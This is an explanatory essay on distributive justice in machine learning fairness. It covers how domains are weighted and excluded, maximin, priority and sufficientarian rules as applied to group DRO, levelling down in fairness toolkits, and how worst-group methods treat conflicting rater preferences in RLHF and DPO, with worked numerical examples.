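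Camera traps raise the same problem on a larger scale. The official test set has 48 cameras, and Jiang and colleagues average accuracy over the 35 that have at least 50 photographs. They explain that some cameras have only a handful, so one error can determine the worst-camera score. If ten cameras have three photographs each and the model is right half the time, the chance that at least one camera scores zero is 74 per cent. Cameras with few photographs also tend to show only some of the species, which makes it hard to tell what caused a low score.

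The 13 excluded cameras are 27 per cent of the locations but have at most 637 photographs between them, or about 1.5 per cent of the total. Removing them hardly changes the overall accuracy, so a reader who looks only at that figure would not notice that they were missing.

Noise does not explain all the bad results, though. Every method had a worst-camera accuracy of zero before the exclusion, and none averaged above 2 per cent afterwards. The methods therefore still misclassified almost every photograph from some cameras with at least 50 photographs. LADDER's average over the 35 cameras, 50.0 per cent, does not show this. Jiang and colleagues report the worst-camera figures in an appendix. They also show that moving the cut-off between 25 and 200 photographs changes LADDER's average by less than four points.

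Some researchers exclude places with few images from training as well as from the score. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the satellite images by country rather than continent, because continents are so varied, and keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. The original collection covers more than 200 countries, so this leaves out at least 175. The stated aim is to have enough data and enough types of land use in each domain, which is reasonable for comparing methods. But the results would be a poor basis for telling a government in one of the excluded countries that the model works there.

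A low count is a reason to doubt a score, but not evidence that the model serves people in that place well. Researchers could pool the small domains and report one figure for all of them, though a good average over 13 places can hide one where the model fails. They could also list the small domains as untested, or collect more data. For "Other", another 96 labelled images would bring the total to 100 and reduce the standard error to about five points.

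### Counting hospitals or counting patients

Patients can be treated unequally even when their hospitals are treated equally. Suppose a company must choose between two diagnostic models for two hospitals.

| | Error rate, large hospital (9,000 patients) | Error rate, small hospital (1,000 patients) | Patients with a wrong result | Average over patients | Average over hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
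| Model P | 8% | 20% | 920 | 9.2% | 14% |
| Model Q | 12% | 12% | 1,200 | 12% | 12% |

Choosing Model Q over Model P avoids 80 errors at the small hospital but adds 360 at the large one, so P is better if each patient counts equally. Q is better if each hospital counts equally, because each patient at the small hospital then counts as much as nine at the large one.

The average over hospitals also depends on what counts as a hospital, and the way an organisation registers its buildings should not affect how a rule weighs people's interests. Suppose the large hospital registers its three sites separately, each with 3,000 patients and the same error rates. Model P's average falls to 11 per cent and Model Q's stays at 12, so Model P now has the lower average, although nothing has changed for any patient.

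Equal weight per hospital makes more sense for forecasting. If the company wants to know how well the model will work at the next hospital that buys it, each existing hospital is one piece of evidence, however many patients it has. Tsibulsky and colleagues take this view, treating domains as random draws from a wider population of domains. The average over patients instead estimates how many people will get a wrong result where the model is already in use.

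There may also be moral reasons to give patients at the small hospital extra weight. For example, they may be poorer or have no other hospital nearby. But these reasons apply equally to patients at the large hospital who are in the same position, so a designer who has such reasons should identify patients by their circumstances rather than by their hospital. A hospital's average can also hide the gaps between patient groups discussed earlier.

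In some datasets, such as the product reviews, each domain is a person. Weighting domains equally then treats people equally, while averaging over reviews would favour those who write the most. Cameras and photographs have no interests of their own, so the weights for camera-trap data should depend on the purpose of the monitoring, such as protecting rare species.

A software default can determine whose errors count before the designer has considered the question. When a designer loads training data by group, the WILDS package picks every group equally often by default. If the groups are the two hospitals, each patient at the small one counts nine times as much in training as each patient at the large one, unless the designer changes the setting.

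Neither average includes a third hospital that supplied no records. If that hospital buys the model, the company can estimate the error rate there only by checking some of the results. If it checks 100 patients and the true error rate is 10 per cent, the estimate will usually be within about six percentage points of the true rate.

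## Is it right to help the worst-off group at others' expense?

A designer who has chosen the groups and the scale still has to decide how much some people may lose so that others can gain. Group DRO sets no limit on this loss. On CelebA it added eight or nine errors for each one it avoided, and its objective would have allowed eight hundred for each one. Researchers often defend such trades by citing the philosopher John Rawls, but his argument was about a society's main institutions and only weakly supports these trades. There is still a good case for accepting some extra errors to help people who are badly served. That case is much weaker when those people gain very little, and almost nonexistent when they gain nothing.

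### Five rules and three models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three models that read scans for 1,000 patients. The patients fall into three groups, and a group's loss is the share of its members who get a wrong result.

| | Group 1 (700 patients) | Group 2 (200 patients) | Group 3 (100 patients) | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 95 |
| Model S | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 121 |
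| Model T | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 187 |

Write L_g for the loss of group g and s_g for its share of the patients. Five common rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | What the designer minimises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | Σ s_g L_g | R |
| Maximin | The highest L_g | S or T |
| Leximin | The highest L_g, then the second highest among models that tie, and so on | T |
| Priority to the worse-off | Σ s_g φ(L_g), where φ is increasing and convex (here, L_g²) | S |
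| Minimum standard | Σ s_g L_g among models with every L_g ≤ t (here, t = 0.30) | S |

Group DRO follows the maximin rule, which computer scientists usually call minimax because they work with losses instead of benefits. The rule ranks S and T equally, since group 3 has a loss of 0.25 under both.

Leximin breaks the tie by comparing group 2's loss, which is 0.20 under S and 0.18 under T, so it selects T. This avoids 4 wrong results in group 2 but adds 70 in group 1. A small difference in measurement could also change the choice. If the hospital had measured group 3's loss under S as 0.249, there would be no tie and leximin would select S. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, warn that naive definitions of the rule are unstable. They use an approximate version, for which they prove that a good result on the training sample carries over to the population.

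Under the priority rule, a given improvement matters more the worse off the people who receive it. With squared losses, cutting a group's loss from 0.40 to 0.30 counts seven times as much as cutting it from 0.10 to zero. Model S wins narrowly, with a score of 0.0187 against 0.0198 for R. Raising losses to some other power p changes the result: R wins up to a power of about 1.9, S from there to about 14, and T above that. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes this family of rules, with the average at one end and maximin at the other. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, connects the same two ends with an exponential:

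(1/λ) × log[(1/n) × Σᵢ exp(λℓᵢ)]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of person i. A λ near zero gives roughly the average loss, and a very large λ gives roughly the highest.

The minimum standard comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. The hospital's decision then depends almost entirely on where the standard is set. At t = 0.45 the hospital would choose R, and at t = 0.20 it would have to reject all three models.

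### Rawls's argument for maximin

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or social position. He argued that they would allow economic inequalities only if these were to "the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in Freeman 2024, *A Response*). He called this the difference principle and ranked it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

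In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that maximin is a sensible rule for such a choice when people have no good basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in each position, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and could be left by the other options with a life they could hardly accept.

Cousins turns the veil of ignorance argument into a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then chooses whose place in it the designer will take, so the designer's best strategy is to make the worst place as good as possible. DRO is based on the same game, played between a learner and an adversary. Cousins also shows that limiting the opponent's options leads to milder rules, including optimizing the average. An uncertainty set can therefore express how cautious people behind the veil ought to be.

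The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin made people behind the veil of ignorance far too cautious. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Under maximin, this person should take the dull job, however small that chance is. Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so choose the society with the highest average utility.

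Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 patients has a 9.5 per cent risk of a wrong result under Model R and a 12.1 per cent risk under Model S. If all errors are equally harmful, Harsanyi's reasoning favours R. But he averaged utility, and errors may do more harm in some groups than in others. Moving from R to S avoids 15 errors in group 3 and adds 41 in the other two groups, so S has the better average if an error in group 3 does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one elsewhere. That might be true if patients in group 3 can't afford a second opinion.

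Rawls's conditions fit the hospital poorly. It knows that a tenth of its patients are in group 3, so it has a good basis for estimating probabilities. Patients also care a great deal about improvements above the minimum, since each improvement means fewer wrong diagnoses. A missed cancer may well be an outcome nobody could accept, but it can happen to patients in every group.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that people behind the veil would reject the difference principle. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. A similar reply to Harsanyi is that the traveller to Chicago runs the risk and also gets the better job, whereas under Model R patients in group 3 bear a 40 per cent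 risk of error and other people get the benefit.

### Two arguments that don't depend on gambling

Rawls also argued from reciprocity. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that the argument's benchmark is an equal division, and that people's present situations are the wrong benchmark if their society is already unjust. Suppose a fourth model, U, has a loss of 0.25 for every group. Model S is better than U for groups 1 and 2 and no worse for group 3, so nobody can complain that others gain at their expense. Model R is worse than U for group 3, so patients in that group can make that complaint. On this argument, the hospital should prefer S to R, even if it already uses R.

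Another way to justify the choice is to compare how much each patient would gain or lose. Moving from R to S lowers the risk for each patient in group 3 by 15 percentage points and raises it by 3 points in group 1 and 10 points in group 2, so nobody loses as much as each patient in group 3 gains. Moving from S to T lowers the risk by 2 points in group 2 and raises it by 10 points in group 1, so S is also better than T by this test.

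The strongest objection to these arguments is that they don't account for how many people are on each side. Model S gives 26 more patients a wrong result than R does. That is a lot of harm to accept for a fairer spread of risk if every wrong result is a missed cancer, but it is much easier to accept if most are false alarms that a second scan would correct.

### What Rawls meant the principle to govern

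*MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) presents minimising the highest group loss as a solution to algorithmic bias based on Rawls's theory. But Rawls intended the difference principle for a society's basic structure, the main institutions that determine people's life prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* says the principle is for regulating basic economic institutions and is unsuitable for deciding on compensation and care for people with serious disabilities. In a 1974 article on maximin, Rawls wrote that the rule was not meant for small-scale questions, such as how doctors should treat their patients. A model that reads scans for one hospital is close to that example.

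Using maximin in each system separately can leave everyone worse off. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the principle locally does not secure fairness across society. Suppose a hospital and a bank serve the same two groups, A and B, and their errors matter equally. The hospital can choose a model with a loss of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, or one with 0.28 for both. The bank can choose 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, or 0.28 for both. Under maximin, each chooses 0.28 for both groups, so each group's total loss is 0.56. If both had chosen the unequal option, each group's total would be 0.40.

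This happens because a different group is worst off in each system. If the same group had the highest loss in both, lowering its loss in each would lower its total. The case for maximin in a single model is therefore stronger when many institutions serve the worst-off group badly.

Rawls also compared people by their prospects over a whole life, which he measured by goods such as income, wealth and opportunities. A high error rate does not show that someone is badly off in this sense. Blond men had the highest error rate in CelebA, but they are not the least advantaged members of society. A hospital following Rawls more closely might give priority to its poorest patients, even if the model made fewer errors on them than on others.

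Error rates also don't show how much harm the errors do. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) separates four moral choices: how to measure benefit and harm, which groups to compare, which differences between people justify unequal outcomes, and what pattern of outcomes is just. Maximin addresses only the last. In the simplest version of the framework, the designer assigns a value to each combination of decision and true outcome. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. A group of 100 patients with 20 false alarms suffers 20 units, while a group of 100 with 5 missed cancers suffers 250. Group DRO on error rates would prioritize the first group because its error rate is higher.

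### Badly off people in well-off groups

Rigobon describes minimising the highest group average loss as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, so it gives no weight to badly served people in a group whose average loss is low.

Rawls also focused on a group rather than the single worst-off person. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) notes that many people read the difference principle as leximin, but that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a broader least advantaged group. So averaging over a group is compatible with his view. But people belong to his group because they are badly off, whereas a group based on sex or race usually includes both well-off and badly off people.

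Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, suggest measuring the expected benefit of the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals, whichever groups they belong to. This resembles CVaR with α at 0.05. They add a separate check on groups, because no real system achieves a just distribution perfectly and one group may bear most of the shortfall. They call the combined approach approximate justice.

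One of their examples shows why both steps matter. Six people with similar talents earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, and three of them belong to a marginalised group. In one case, members of the marginalised group alternate with the others along the wage scale. In another, they have the three lowest wages. The lowest wage is 10 euros in both cases, so the cases are equally good under maximin, but the second suggests that the marginalised group has worse opportunities.

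Group averages can mislead under a minimum standard too. Suppose everyone needs 50 units of some good. In one group of 100 people, 95 have 51 units and 5 have 10, averaging 48.95. In another, 95 have 49 units and 5 have 90, averaging 51.05. A test based on averages would pass the second group, where 95 people fall short, and fail the first, where only 5 do. Hertweck and colleagues would instead measure the share of each group that reaches the standard.

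However, looking only at individuals doesn't solve the hospital's problem. Each patient's result is either right or wrong, and Models R, S and T all give wrong results to more than 5 per cent of patients, so the worst-off 5 per cent do equally badly under all three. The hospital has to compare risks, which requires grouping patients in some way.

### How much priority should the worst-off get?

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished giving priority to the worse-off from valuing equality. He compared badly off people to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, on the priority view, helping people in group 3 matters more because their risk is high, whatever the risk in groups 1 and 2.

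Maximin is the extreme form of this priority. Cousins points out that one can derive it by requiring every transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one to count as an improvement, however inefficient the transfer. Suppose the hospital could change Model S so that group 3's loss fell from 0.25 to 0.249, while group 1's rose from 0.08 to 0.18. The change would prevent one error per 1,000 patients in group 3 and add 100 per 1,000 in group 1. A designer who follows maximin has to accept it, while one who minimises squared losses would reject it.

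The priority rule also makes explicit how much an error in one group counts relative to an error in another. With squared losses, an extra error counts in proportion to the group's current loss. Under Model R, an extra error in group 3 therefore counts eight times as much as one in group 1, because 0.40 is eight times 0.05. Under Model S, it counts about three times as much. If eight seems too high, the hospital can use a lower power. With a power of 1.5, the ratio under Model R is 2.8, and the rule selects Model R. The data don't determine the right power, but patients and doctors can at least argue about a number like this.

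A minimum standard is more suitable when there is a real threshold. Hertweck and colleagues describe a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, whereas giving eight people five units each saves those eight. A model may have such a threshold if doctors would stop using it above a certain error rate. Without one, it is hard to explain why a loss of 0.30 is acceptable and 0.31 is not.

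When a sacrifice is necessary, priority is usually easier to defend than maximin because it still takes into account the size of the gains and losses. Maximin becomes more plausible when the worst-off group is also badly off in other parts of life and the extra errors for everyone else are minor.

### Sacrifices that help nobody

Model U has the same loss for every group, so a hospital that cared only about equality would choose it. But choosing U over S would be levelling down, because U gives a wrong result to 119 more patients in group 1 and 10 more in group 2 without helping anyone in group 3.

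Parfit used such cases to challenge the idea that equality is good in itself. If it is, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because they would no longer be better off than the blind. Many egalitarians reply that they also care about how well people's lives go, so they would still think blinding people made things much worse overall. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that measure only the gap between groups.

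Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods are rules of this kind. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first flag more Black patients whose results were uncertain, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. If a gap remains when catching more would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can still close it by telling some white patients whom the model had flagged that they are at low risk.

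Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the model identifies 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Flagging more Black patients raises the number identified from 60 to 70. Lowering the number of white patients identified from 80 to 70 then makes the two rates equal, but ten more of them go without follow-up care and no Black patient benefits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why fairness software tends to close gaps partly by harming the better-off group. Most fairness measures require two groups to have equal rates but don't set the level. The designer then looks for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to help some people in one group and harm some in the other. In tests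 with two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360, the methods raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's, which researchers cannot see if they report only the gap.

### When every group loses

Some methods do even worse, harming both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, comparing people labelled male with everyone else. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training to hide gender from the model, and penalties on the gap between groups. The paper compared each with the same kind of network trained without it and averaged the results over 13 labels. All the existing methods reduced accuracy for both groups, and they often looked fairer only because the better-served group lost more.

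Zietlow and colleagues trace this to the same problem that made group DRO fail in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiments. Large networks fit almost every training example, so the training data shows hardly any gap between groups for a penalty to correct. The gap on new images comes mainly from differences in how well the network generalises for each group. Making the network less accurate can reduce that gap, since a model that guesses at random treats both groups equally.

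Their own method uses an image generator to create new training examples for whichever group currently does worst. The table shows the results on CelebA, averaged over 32 labels. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the true positive rates for people labelled male and for everyone else.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images | 89.41 → 89.57 | 85.68 → 85.93 | 23.18 → 25.00 |
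| Four groups, 160,000 images | 87.37 → 85.77 | 61.74 → 68.06 | 21.99 → 12.27 |

With two groups, average and worst-group accuracy both rose slightly, but the gap between them widened. A designer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model. With four groups, one for each combination of gender and label, the worst group gained 6.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Creating new images without targeting the worst group raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points, so in this experiment, helping that group substantially did lower accuracy for others.

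Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their accuracy on the worst-off group. Their list of methods did not include group DRO, which did help the worst-off group on CelebA.

### Finding models that waste nothing

Judging models by their worst-off group rules out most levelling down, but not all. Models S, T and U all have a highest loss of 0.25, so maximin ranks them equally, even though S is better than U for two groups and no worse for the third. Maximin guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative lowers every group's loss. Model U meets this condition because no alternative lowers group 3's loss. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) shows that any weakly Pareto optimal model with equal losses for all groups must be a maximin solution, since a lower highest loss would mean a lower loss for every group. Group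 DRO can therefore stop at a model like U and miss improvements for some groups that would not harm the others.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, close this loophole by considering only models that allow no Pareto improvement and choosing the one whose worst-off group has the lowest loss. They find it by searching over group weights, where each set of weights leads to a model that minimises the weighted loss. For the hospital, this rule excludes U but leaves S and T tied.

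Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, allow the designer to use any measure of fairness. Their method, BADR, solves one problem inside another:

minimise over λ: Fair(θ_λ), where θ_λ minimises Σ λ_g L_g(θ)

The inner problem finds the best model for given group weights λ, and the outer problem changes the weights to reduce the chosen measure of unfairness. The search therefore never moves to a model that is fairer only because it is less accurate than it needs to be. Adding a penalty to the average loss does not prevent this. When Tanji and colleagues used such a penalty to train models that predict employment for men and women, the models often had higher losses than necessary for at least one group.

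They also state that every maximin solution is Pareto efficient if the group losses are convex, but convexity alone is not enough. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and two groups with convex losses, where group 1's loss is always 1 and group 2's is w². Every w between −1 and 1 is a maximin solution because its highest loss is 1, but only w = 0 is Pareto efficient. Strict convexity, the condition Han and colleagues use, is enough. If another model had a lower loss for some group without raising any other group's loss, the model halfway between it and the maximin solution would have a lower loss than the maximin solution for every group. The highest loss would then be lower too, so the original model could not have been a maximin solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so their designers have to check directly whether a model is Pareto efficient.

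But Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. Model T is efficient, because none of the other models is at least as good for every group. It also minimises the weighted loss if the three groups have weights of 4, 36 and 60 per cent. A designer who used BADR to reduce the gap between the highest and lowest loss could therefore end up with T, where the gap is 0.07, instead of S, where it is 0.17. Choosing T over S adds 70 errors in group 1 and avoids 4 in group 2, and group 3 gains nothing.

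Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose levelling up, in which the designer sets a minimum standard for every group, such as a rate of detected cancers, and lowers one group's performance only if that is necessary to help another. They tested the idea on census records, using a separate threshold for each group. A standard fairness method raised the rate of positive decisions for women and lowered it for men. Levelling up gave women the same rate without lowering the men's rate or accuracy. These results are from the training data, which makes them clearer but a less reliable guide to new cases.

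The standard must also limit other kinds of error. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a model can detect every positive case by labelling everyone positive. A cancer model that did this would meet any detection standard but be useless for deciding whom to scan.

### Can levelling down be justified?

The best defence of levelling down is that it can bring benefits outside the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a county in Oregon that faced a lawsuit over its decision to let same-sex couples marry. It stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled. This took something away from opposite-sex couples without immediately helping same-sex couples. But it was temporary and treated both kinds of relationship as equal, and many gay and lesbian people saw it as support for their cause.

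A developer could try something similar by making a model less accurate for the largest group of customers. A company that was willing to sell the model when it failed only a minority would then have a financial reason to fix it.

Levelling down may also remove an unfair advantage. If a college spends far more on men's sport than on women's and can't afford to raise women's funding to the same level, it may have to spend less on men's sport. Equality can also matter for how people treat one another, since lasting privileges can encourage arrogance in those who have them and damage the self-respect of those who don't.

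These arguments rarely apply to a model's errors. Money for sport is limited, so cutting one team's budget can pay for another's, but detecting a white patient's cancer does not usually make a Black patient's harder to detect. Lowering accuracy also does not put pressure on a company by itself, especially if nobody outside the company knows about it. A developer who wants to create pressure could refuse to release the model until it works well enough for every group, rather than use a deliberately weakened version on patients.

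Taking a benefit away from everyone can also deepen the insult to the group that lacked it. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black residents still could not swim there, and the closure showed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

Whether a sacrifice is wasteful can depend on facts that the model's designer does not control, such as how many patients a hospital can scan. If the hospital can scan every patient the cancer model flags, flagging fewer white patients helps nobody. If it can scan only 100 of them, flagging fewer white patients frees scans for Black patients, some of whom may have cancers that the hospital would otherwise have missed.

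## Whose preferences count when a language model is trained on people who disagree?

Every group of patients would agree that missing a cancer is a mistake, but people who compare two chatbot answers may disagree about which is better, and more data will not settle the matter. Using worst-group training then means choosing between people's wishes, not just their error rates. This training has helped minority raters in small experiments, but mostly where the model could satisfy both groups. When it cannot satisfy both, careless or extreme raters can determine the result. Giving groups different answers avoids much of the conflict, but some questions need one answer for everyone.

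### From comparisons to a trained model

In preference training, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward r and

probability of choosing a over b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If a's reward is higher by 1, a rater chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99 per cent of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

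The loss on a comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave the rater's choice. In the hair-colour task, each photograph has one label, so a perfect model would have zero loss for every group. But suppose two groups always choose opposite answers to the same prompt. If a shared model predicts one answer with probability p, the groups' losses are −log p and −log(1 − p). The larger of these is lowest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.69, and more data cannot reduce it further.

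Worst-group loss measures how badly a model predicts the choices of the group it predicts worst. The loss can be high because the group had too little weight in training, because the group disagrees with other groups, or because its members disagree with each other.

### The first worst-group methods

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO's objective to DPO:

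minimise over π: max over groups g of L_DPO(π; g)

Here π is the language model and L_DPO is its average loss on group g's comparisons. They tested a close variant with a squared loss on the small language model Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. Compared with training on the average loss, the robust method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the gaps between countries. It gave extra weight to two countries whose choices the model predicted poorly before preference training.

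But each prompt named the country, so the model could learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. The experiment shows that worst-group training can spread a model's training more evenly across groups, but not which answer the model would learn if groups that disagree had to share one. The experiment also hides disagreement within countries. If 40 per cent of people choose one option and 35 per cent another, the second view can appear only as a rejected answer. Ramesh and colleagues add that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

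Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train one model to give the same answers to everyone. They maximise the lowest average reward of any group, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. The method doesn't need group labels, because it infers the groups from people's choices:

1. Start with a separate reward model for each group, with the designer choosing how many groups there are.
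2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model, at each step improving it for the group whose average reward is currently lowest.

In one test, 80 per cent of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This is a clear improvement, but the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so neither group had to give anything up.

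A larger test used GPT-4 to imitate raters with different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 66.8 per cent of the first group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the reward model predicted 71.6 per cent of its choices but only 42.0 per cent of the minority's, so it was wrong about the minority more often than right. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the untrained model. The group before the slash is the majority in the 10:1 mix.

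| Pair of groups | One reward model, equal mix | One reward model, 10:1 mix | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| 2 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| 3 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for minorities than training on the 10:1 mix. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning its groups from an equal mix of raters, so the first column is a fairer comparison, and the gains over it for the same minorities are 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences mean little.

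### How careless or extreme raters can take over

Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a long answer. Raters in group 1 choose the short answer 95 per cent of the time. Raters in group 2, which is the same size, click at random. The model predicts that a rater will choose the short answer with probability p, and it gives everyone the short answer with that same probability.

| The designer minimises | Share of short answers | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 |
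|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.5% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Worst-group loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Largest regret | 75% | 0.34 | 0.84 |

Group 2's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. Worst-group training therefore sets p to 0.5, which overrides group 1's clear preference without benefiting the people in group 2, who click at random. Comparing groups by regret avoids this problem, as it did for callers on bad telephone lines.

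Another weakness of maximin on rewards is that comparisons only determine the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards therefore changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Suppose the chatbot comments on people's writing. Group 1's reward is 1 higher for blunt comments than for gentle ones, and group 2's is 5 higher for gentle comments than for blunt ones. Maximin can favor only blunt comments or only gentle ones, depending on the constant added to each group's rewards.

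| Answer with a reward of zero | Average reward, group 1 | Average reward, group 2 | Blunt comments under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the group likes less | p | 5(1 − p) | 83% |
| The one the group likes more | p − 1 | −5p | 17% |

If zero is set at each group's less-liked answer, group 2 looks well off because its preference is strong, so group 1 mostly gets its way. If zero is set at each group's favourite, group 2 has more to lose and mostly gets its way. Raters could then gain by exaggerating, because half of the comments would have been blunt if both gaps had been 1. They could exaggerate just by choosing more consistently, since a gap of 1 means choosing gentle comments 73 per cent of the time and a gap of 5 means choosing them 99 per cent of the time. Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes half of the comments blunt whatever the gaps but, like relative improvement,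 ignores how much people care.

A few people can have a large effect in real data too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers, and calculated how much each person would gain from a trained model relative to a random choice between the answers. Some people did worse than under random choice, both when the model was trained to maximise the average gain and when it was trained with ordinary RLHF.

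Requiring a minimum gain for everyone protected these people but lowered the average gain, and a higher minimum lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a few people for whom the minimum was binding. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the minimum works by adding weight to exactly those people, so a designer can see whose preferences reduce other people's gains the most. Their model assumes that 15 features of an answer capture what people want, but these features may miss some of the reasons those few people disagreed.

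### Can comparisons show how much people care?

Someone who tries to avoid these problems by maximising average satisfaction may not achieve even that with ordinary preference training, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one of them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe RLHF as training a model for a "mythical" user whose rewards best explain everyone's pooled choices. They ask how well this model serves real users. If each person gets a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each answer, then

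distortion = (highest average utility that any allowed model could reach) / (average utility of the trained model)

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the benefit they could have had. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more.

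Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, whose method appears below, restate the construction behind the main lower bound. When β is 4, the construction gives the following case for two answers, X and Y.

| | Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts for X | 17% | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| Everyone else | 83% | 0 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.17 | 0.083 | 50% |

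X provides twice the average benefit of Y, yet the pooled choices are evenly split. They would also be evenly split if Y were the answer with a few enthusiasts. If there are many answers and only one has enthusiasts, a method that sees one comparison per person can do little better than guess. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then be as high as

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

which is about 2.07 when β is 4, and close to β/2 when β is large. More reliable raters make the problem worse, because someone with a slight preference then chooses almost as consistently as an enthusiast.

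Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head choices. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model must stay close to the original.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) If the two match, and the developer limits how extreme the fitted rewards can be, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. If they don't match, the loss in a typical case grows roughly in proportion to β times the logarithm of the mismatch. This considerably weakens the case against RLHF and gives developers a practical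 remedy, which is to collect comparisons of the model's own answers.

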